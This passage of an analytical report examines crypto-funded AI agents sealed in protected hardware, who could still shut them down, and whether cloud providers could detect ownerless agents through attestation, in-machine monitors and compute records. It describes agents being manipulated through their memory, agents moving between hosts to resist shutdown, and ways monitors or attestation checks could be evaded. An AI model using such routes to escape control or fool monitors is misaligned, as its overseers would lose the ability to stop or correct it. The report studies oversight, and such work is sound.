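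Outsiders could also influence the sealed agents without breaking in. The agents stored the replies they received on X, and trolls repeated an insult until an agent started using it. A developer told Hu and colleagues about another case, in which people flooded an agent's feed with posts about "Betty's token" until it behaved as though it owned that coin.

Published accounts differ on whether the developers could stop the agents. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, state that even the original developers could not. But in 2025 the same two researchers reported that the developers had a kill switch they could use on any agent at will. A developer also told Hu and colleagues that the server automatically stopped running an agent if the value of its coin fell for two weeks. The 2025 accounts are more convincing because they draw on interviews with developers, and the 2026 paper does not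 report that anyone removed the switch.

### An agent in AWS Nitro Enclaves

Freysa, an AI agent launched in November 2024, guarded a prize fund while members of the public competed to talk it into giving the money away. According to *Freysa*, an early 2025 blog post by the analyst onchainlu, the agent's wallet key was held in a Nitro Enclave, AWS's own protected hardware, which also signed its transactions. By February 2025, the project had awarded more than $103,000 over five challenges.

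Srikar Varadaraj, who created the agent, could not change its core operations while it was running, but between set periods a committee could approve new code if enough members agreed. The new enclave checked that the old one had been running authorised code before accepting the old one's memory.

Freysa also depended on people to pay for outside services, probably including its language model, since Nitro Enclaves have no GPU. AWS staff had no ordinary way to read the wallet key, but AWS could have shut down the machine that contained the enclave.

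### What followed in 2026

A newer agent, Sovra, draws cartoons that criticise big technology companies. EigenCloud, which sells computing with attestation, built Sovra and launched it in February 2026. Every six hours, Sovra auctions the right to request a cartoon and takes payment in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. It also sells product placements, according to EigenCloud.

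EigenCloud's launch announcement, *Sovra* (2026), called earlier agents puppets because their owners could change their instructions. It said Sovra held its own X login and paid for its own computing. But according to its roadmap, Sovra had yet to pay for computing and the model or take ownership of the X account, and its creators had yet to give up ownership. So Sovra already had customers at launch, but people still owned the business.

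EigenCloud did not specify where Sovra's model ran. Its kit for building similar agents can send requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to the research firm Sacra.

Other companies make similar claims. Autonomys' *an ai agent that manages its own compute and remembers itself* promotes an agent that runs on Secret Network, another provider of protected machines, and uses keys that no human sees. But agents that fund their own operations are still rare. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which classifies projects combining AI and blockchains, puts them in one of the categories with the fewest projects.

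### Who could still have stopped them?

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that owning a wallet does not free an agent from human control, because people can still shut down the models and servers it uses. The table shows whether people could do this in each of the four projects. Some entries are inferred from how the project worked.

| Who | Tee Hee | Spore.fun | Freysa | Sovra at launch |
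|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Could unplug its only machine | Had a kill switch | Could stop paying for outside services | Still owned it |
| Outside model company | Could refuse its requests | None, if Phala ran the model as reported | Probably could refuse its requests | Could refuse its requests, if it used an outside model |
| Hosting company | Could switch off the machine | Phala could stop its servers | AWS could stop the machine | EigenCloud could stop the machine |
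| Coin holders | No coin | Could trigger a shutdown by selling | No known power to stop it | No coin |

Spore.fun depended on the fewest companies, but its developers came from the company that ran its servers. People who owned a parent agent's coin could also vote on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

X could also restrict these agents. It limits how often accounts can post, requires a verified phone number for some automated accounts, and can suspend accounts it considers manipulative. Suspending an agent's account would not have stopped its program, but a Spore.fun agent that could no longer advertise its coin might soon have run out of money.

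Three of the people Hu and colleagues interviewed said that withdrawing the services an agent needs would deactivate it. One, a developer at a gaming studio, said that most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". But a developer at a hosting company said it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good.

An agent would be harder to stop if it could move between hosts. Some networks let thousands of independent owners rent out computers for cryptocurrency, so an agent that lost one machine might continue on another. EigenCloud says Sovra's encrypted backups would let it restart elsewhere with the same memory, even if its developer or cloud provider objected. If an agent could also pay for its own machines and run an open-weight model on them, no single company could easily shut it down.

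However, moving to strangers' computers would make the agent's secrets less safe. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that encryption and attestation are not enough without evidence about who physically controls the hardware and whether it is protected from tampering. The memory attacks of 2025 are easier to carry out for someone with a server at home than for an intruder in a guarded data centre.

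### Why builders want the seal

The main argument for sealing an agent is that it makes the agent's independence believable. If Ayrey had secretly written Truth Terminal's posts, its followers would have had no way to find out. Tee Hee's followers could check that only the published program controlled the account, at least for the first seven days.

The seal can also protect people's money. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying such agents and analysed ten public recordings. One developer said people trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off its coins. Another said anyone who deposits money with an agent needs proof that its developer has no secret way in. A third interviewee wanted agents to keep applying an organisation's spending rules after the people who wrote them had left.

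These are good reasons to keep one developer from having secret control, but they do not show that the agent deserves trust. Freysa's challenges relied on the possibility that a stranger could talk the agent into paying, which sealing the wallet key would not prevent. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do", but the researchers cite evidence that language models can deceive. Their sample was small and consisted mainly of people working in the field, so the interviews are better evidence of why people build these agents than of whether the benefits are real.

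### Who corrects the faults, and who answers for them?

Critics worry that a seal that keeps out a dishonest developer also keeps out an honest one trying to fix a mistake. One interviewee, the creator of a social app, said its agents sometimes posted things that broke the community's norms, and that nobody could delete them. Hu and colleagues see a dilemma, because an emergency stop would bring back the human control the seal was meant to remove.

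A reasonable compromise would be to let people stop an agent only if several of them agree in public, since investors mainly fear that one person will interfere in secret. Freysa's committee already worked somewhat like this for software updates, and one interviewee suggested that a similar group could freeze an agent. The agent would no longer be completely independent, but investors would keep most of their protection against a dishonest developer. The group would need to act quickly, though, and Freysa's committee could change the code only between set periods.

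Spore.fun's automatic shutdown would be a poor substitute because it depended on the price of a coin. Agents would have kept running or shut down according to their popularity with traders, regardless of whether they were harmful.

The other main objection is that nobody may be answerable for the harm an agent causes. Hu and Rong (2026) consider each business that such an agent depends on, from the cable company to the server owner. Each can reasonably say that it doesn't control what the agent does, and the server owner cannot see what the agent does. The agent is not a legal person, so a victim cannot sue it.

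This objection is weaker for the four projects described here. A company that cannot see inside a machine can still obey an order to switch it off, and the creators had publicly linked themselves to their agents. One developer told Hu and colleagues that, although someone else had launched an agent's coin, "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible". Responsibility is harder to assign for Spore.fun's later generations, since it is unclear who should compensate a trader who loses money on a coin issued by an agent's grandchild. It would be harder still if Sovra's creators gave up ownership as planned.

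Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold Truth Terminal's assets, with trustees to guide the agent's development. The trustees would be accountable for the agent, but only a cooperative creator would set up such a trust.

The AI safety forum post *ode to tunnel vision* raised the concern that a $10 billion market had grown around "commercializing rogue AI" with little public attention. Hu and colleagues give that figure as the total market value of such agents in December 2024. "Rogue" is misleading for the projects described here, because their creators released the agents deliberately and kept ways to stop them.

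Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* distinguishes rogue agents from sovereign ones, which pay their own bills and have no human owner. It describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face as rogue but not sovereign, because they did not copy their weights or try to find replacement computers. It expects sovereign agents to appear sooner or later.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also consider self-supporting agents a near-term possibility. On their project page, they suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power. That might catch an agent that was spreading quickly, but one that kept renting the same GPU machine would make few purchases to notice.

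## Can software checks replace staff access?

A provider that cannot read a customer's machine could still require it to report a few facts, such as which software had started, whether an agreed monitor had found anything, or what kind of computation the chips had done. No employee would see the customer's data. Researchers designed most of these methods for other purposes, such as verifying treaties on very large AI models, so how they would work on an ownerless AI workload is partly inference.

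Providers will probably have more machines they cannot read. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would most improve AI security, and confidential computing ranked fourth in importance.

### Attestation as a condition of renting

Customers normally use attestation to check a machine before trusting it with a secret. A provider could use it the other way round, by refusing to connect a powerful machine to the network until the machine had proved what it was running. A scheme for GPU machines might work like this:

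1. The provider rents its high-end GPUs only with confidential virtual machines and publishes a list of approved startup images.
2. A customer who wants to use a different image submits its fingerprint and names a person who will answer for the machine.
3. The machine starts without network access. The provider sends it a random number, and the machine returns a signed report containing that number and its measurements.
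4. The provider checks that the chip maker's certificates support the signature, that the measurements match an approved image, and that the random number is the one it sent. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sets out the same three checks for proving which AI model a public agency used.
5. If everything matches, the control plane connects the machine. The provider repeats the check whenever the machine restarts.

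The provider would have to trust the chip maker, because anyone able to certify a chip's keys could, in principle, produce valid reports for any software (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). But the provider would be safer from forgery than most people who rely on attestation, because the shell company cannot fit an interposer in the provider's data centre. The provider also knows which chip should have signed the report, so it could reject one signed with a key stolen from another server.

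Customers would have to trust the provider to apply the rule fairly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines, reports that customers of most public clouds already depend on the provider to carry out attestation. In those clouds, the provider would write the rule, run the check and judge the result.

The shell company would have to disclose very little. If it used a standard Linux image with a popular model server, its measurements would match those of many other customers. Attestation identifies software but does not show that a person is responsible for it. Only the name in step 2 addresses responsibility, and the provider would have to check that name by ordinary means.

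The provider could require the named person to renew the approval every few months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a stricter proposal, in which a chip slows down or stops unless an authority renews its licence. An abandoned agent would fail a renewal that required somebody to attend a meeting, but it might pass one that required only an email reply.

### Can attestation cover behaviour?

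Approved software can still behave unexpectedly. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built two small servers to process photographs, with checks modelled on Apple's private cloud. Both programs were on the approved list, passed the same checks and returned identical images for 27 test photographs. But one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly. They quote an older paper by Haldar and colleagues to explain the problem: "Cryptography is good at certifying entities — it is not suitable for certifying behavior." They did not test Apple's own servers and do not claim that Apple does this.

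*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a way to show a provider that software has passed an inspection without disclosing the source code or the program. One protected machine builds the program from its source code, and another runs automated tests on the same code. Each issues a signed certificate containing the code's fingerprint. If the fingerprints match, the provider could confirm that the running program came from code that had passed the tests. Imamura tried this on Intel SGX with a tool that looks for security flaws in Python code. Such an audit could check an agent's harness, but what an agent does also depends on its model and on the instructions it receives later.

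*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting to an agent's actions instead. Its system, AEGIS, is for AI agents on supercomputers, where users submit authorised jobs. It derives limits from each job and attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within them. An escaped agent might fail this check because nobody had authorised its job, but an abandoned agent could pass for years by doing only the work it was given by an organisation that has since dissolved.

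Providers could enforce the basic rental condition with products already on sale. Ansari judges that attestation of AI workloads still needs research before regulators could rely on it, partly because GPUs in confidential mode could not work together. Nvidia has since removed that limit for up to eight GPUs. Maintaining the list of approved software and checking the people named on it would be harder.

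### An agreed monitor inside the machine

A monitor inside the protected machine could read much of its contents while revealing almost nothing to the provider. The provider and the customer would agree on the monitor's code and on a short list of findings it may report. Attestation would then prove that the monitor had started with the machine.

A customer with full control of a machine can normally switch off any program on it, so the monitor needs protection from the customer. AMD's SEV-SNP divides the inside of a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels. *RealmEye* (2026) describes a research system, 00SEVen, that puts its monitor on the highest level, where the customer's operating system cannot read or alter it. On request from outside, the monitor lists the running programs and checks for tampering with the table that directs programs' requests to the operating system. Such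 a monitor could work on the confidential machines that Google's VM Threat Detection has to skip. *RealmEye* presents a version for Arm processors, which lack AMD's privilege levels.

Suppose the shell company accepted such a monitor as a condition of renting. Each week, the monitor might report whether an agent harness had been running and whether anyone had logged in during the past 90 days. If a harness had been running and nobody had logged in, the provider would phone the company. The report would reveal nothing about the agent's task. A well-run automated business could produce the same result, so it would not justify a shutdown.

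Everyone would have to trust the chip maker, the monitor's author and anyone who could update the monitor. The customer would also need a limit on the questions, because a provider that could keep inventing new ones could eventually learn what is on the machine. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 freely chosen questions could pick out one item from about a million.

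The monitor also has to keep working after startup. Gloria Z warns that an intruder who took over the operating system could alter programs after they were measured at launch. Settings are another weakness. In its audit of WhatsApp's private AI design, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed that a setting left out of the measurement can change what software does without changing the software's fingerprint.

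Gloria Z also points out that whoever runs the data centre could get around this approach by starting a second confidential machine with no monitor. That would defeat a treaty inspector, who suspects the company running the data centre. It is less of a problem for a provider investigating a customer, since the provider starts every machine on its own hosts. But an agent could keep its harness on a cheap machine that the rule did not cover, or with another provider.

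### What private AI services do about abuse

Some companies already run AI models on machines whose data their own staff cannot read. Apple does this for requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no remote login or debugging tools and run only code that Apple has signed. Log entries can leave a server only if they are of a kind that Apple has specified and audited in advance. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in a public log can open it. The servers delete the user's data after replying.

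Apple does not describe any system that monitors for abusive requests. Each request carries a single-use credential that proves it is authorised without identifying the user, and a relay run by an outside company hides the device's internet address. Apple can therefore reject requests without a valid credential, but the design prevents its staff from reading a harmful request or tracing it to a person.

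In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of this work would run on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Google owns these machines, but Apple keeps complete control of the service's software. This is closer to an ordinary rental, except that Google knows which company to contact if something goes wrong.

Tinfoil, a smaller company, does check for abuse in one of its products. Its *Security and Privacy FAQ* explains that software inside the protected machine compares the chatbot's answers with part of the company's usage policy. If an answer breaks the policy, Tinfoil receives a one-bit flag and the conversation's ID, attached to the user's account. The conversation and the type of violation stay inside the machine. Under the company's *Privacy Policy*, repeated violations can lead to suspension or a ban. Staff can therefore act against a user without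 reading what the user wrote, but they have to rely on the software's judgment.

The check covers only Tinfoil Chat. It does not cover the API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to a model, or Containers, in which customers run software of their choice. An agent's harness would normally use an API, and the shell company's machine most resembles a Container, so an ownerless agent could use Tinfoil without being subject to the check. Tinfoil would still have billing records and, for each API request, the internet address, the time, the model's name and the amount of text processed.

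Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added a confidential version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. The new version runs each customer's model on a confidential virtual machine with Nvidia GPUs. Cohere's *Security Model* lists both Cohere and the cloud provider among the parties that customers need not trust. Kerner (2026) writes in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that every answer comes with an attestation report, though it was unclear whether the machine was checked afresh for each request. Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data. That would reassure customers about Cohere, but it would not show Cohere whether a customer was misusing the model.

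Tinfoil can put a monitor in its chat service because it chooses the software. The customer chooses the software on a rented machine, so the provider would have to make the monitor a condition of the contract and restrict what else the customer could run. Even a willing customer has to take part in an audit. Tinfoil reported in June 2026 that the organisation Pour Demain had used Containers to examine the inner workings of a 744-billion-parameter model without seeing its weights. An ownerless AI workload would have nobody to arrange such an audit.

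### Records of what the chips did

Another group of proposals would check what kind of computation a machine had performed. The main work is on international agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how countries could oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Applied to a cloud customer, the method would go roughly as follows:

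1. The customer declares its work, for example 4,000 hours of inference with a named model.
2. The chip, or a device attached to it, records fingerprints of the model, the inputs and the outputs.
3. An inspector picks some of these records at random. A separate set of computers that both sides trust repeats the work and compares the results.
4. The inspector adds up the declared work and compares it with what the chips could have done in that time. A large gap suggests undeclared work.

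The totals may not match even when the customer is honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations that actually took 1.5 times as many, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory.

Small gaps matter in a treaty. Gloria Z estimated that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in one proposed treaty. At the same speed, the shell company's single GPU would take about 32 years. A rule meant to catch large training projects would therefore not cover the shell company, and extending it to single GPUs would mean examining a huge number of ordinary customers.

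A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can show that a computer ran a particular model correctly, without repeating the calculation or revealing the model or the data. But Bicakci considers such proofs far too slow for models with tens of billions of parameters, which would include the shell company's.

New hardware could keep more reliable records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor", a security chip that turns low-level records of an AI chip's work into broader statements about it. The customer would have to trust the processor's designers but could keep its model and data secret. According to Ansari, there is no working prototype of a chip that measures its own computing in this way. Such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread. Nvidia's H100 already counts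 its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not for resisting a dishonest user.

If a developer's secret model had been stolen, these records could identify an exact copy on the shell company's machine, provided they included a trustworthy fingerprint of the weights. External measurements cannot do this. Tinfoil already attests to the weights of its own models in this way. A thief could avoid a match by compressing or slightly retraining the model.

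Software checks would not show whether anybody was in charge of a machine, because a guarantee processor can check only claims that people can state in precise technical terms. It might be able to check that the machine ran inference, but it could not check that someone answers for the machine.

The customer's declaration may be more useful than the technical check, because a person has to make it. Baker and colleagues also propose interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, and they note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A provider could apply the same rule to its customers. If the contract required a named person to answer questions and nobody did, the provider would not need to prove that the workload was ownerless.

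### Objections and replies

Recognising AI software is difficult under all of these schemes. Changing a single character in a program gives it a different fingerprint, so an agent could evade a list of forbidden programs with a trivial edit. A list of permitted programs would be harder to evade, but it would obstruct customers who write their own software or update it every day. Approving only the startup image would let those customers work normally, but it would also let an agent install any software afterwards. A provider could make the machine block every unapproved program, as private AI services try to do, but few customers who rent a general-purpose computer would accept that.

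Lawful customers would also lose some privacy. The hospital in the earlier support case might accept a monitor that looked for agents, then find that the provider had added searches for pirated films or political documents. Gloria Z argues that safety checks do not require mass surveillance if they examine how software handles data and keep the data inside the machine. Publishing the monitor's code and every update would make a wider search harder to hide. Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards reasonably address the privacy concern if the monitor can report only a short, fixed list of findings, but they would not be enough if the provider could change the monitor whenever it wished.

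Cloudflare, an internet services company, is in the early stages of developing anonymous credentials that let a website limit or block an abusive user without identifying anyone. This technology could help a provider restrict a misbehaving machine, but the provider must eventually be able to identify someone responsible for the machine.

Small providers might struggle to afford the recent processors and GPUs they would need, and the staff to review images and deal with customers whose machines failed a check. They could share or outsource some of this work. Cohere, for instance, uses Intel's attestation service to check its machines, and several small providers could use one list of approved images. A regulator could also exempt small providers, but an agent looking for a host would then know to choose one of them.

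The same problem arises between countries. Ansari notes that customers can split their work among providers or move to places with weaker rules, and that cloud providers have no control over computers in a customer's own building. The usual reply is that only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could impose conditions on whoever buys them. That argument is strongest for projects that need thousands of new chips. An agent that can run on one older GPU has many more places to run, and could move much more easily than a lawful business with staff, contracts and stored data.
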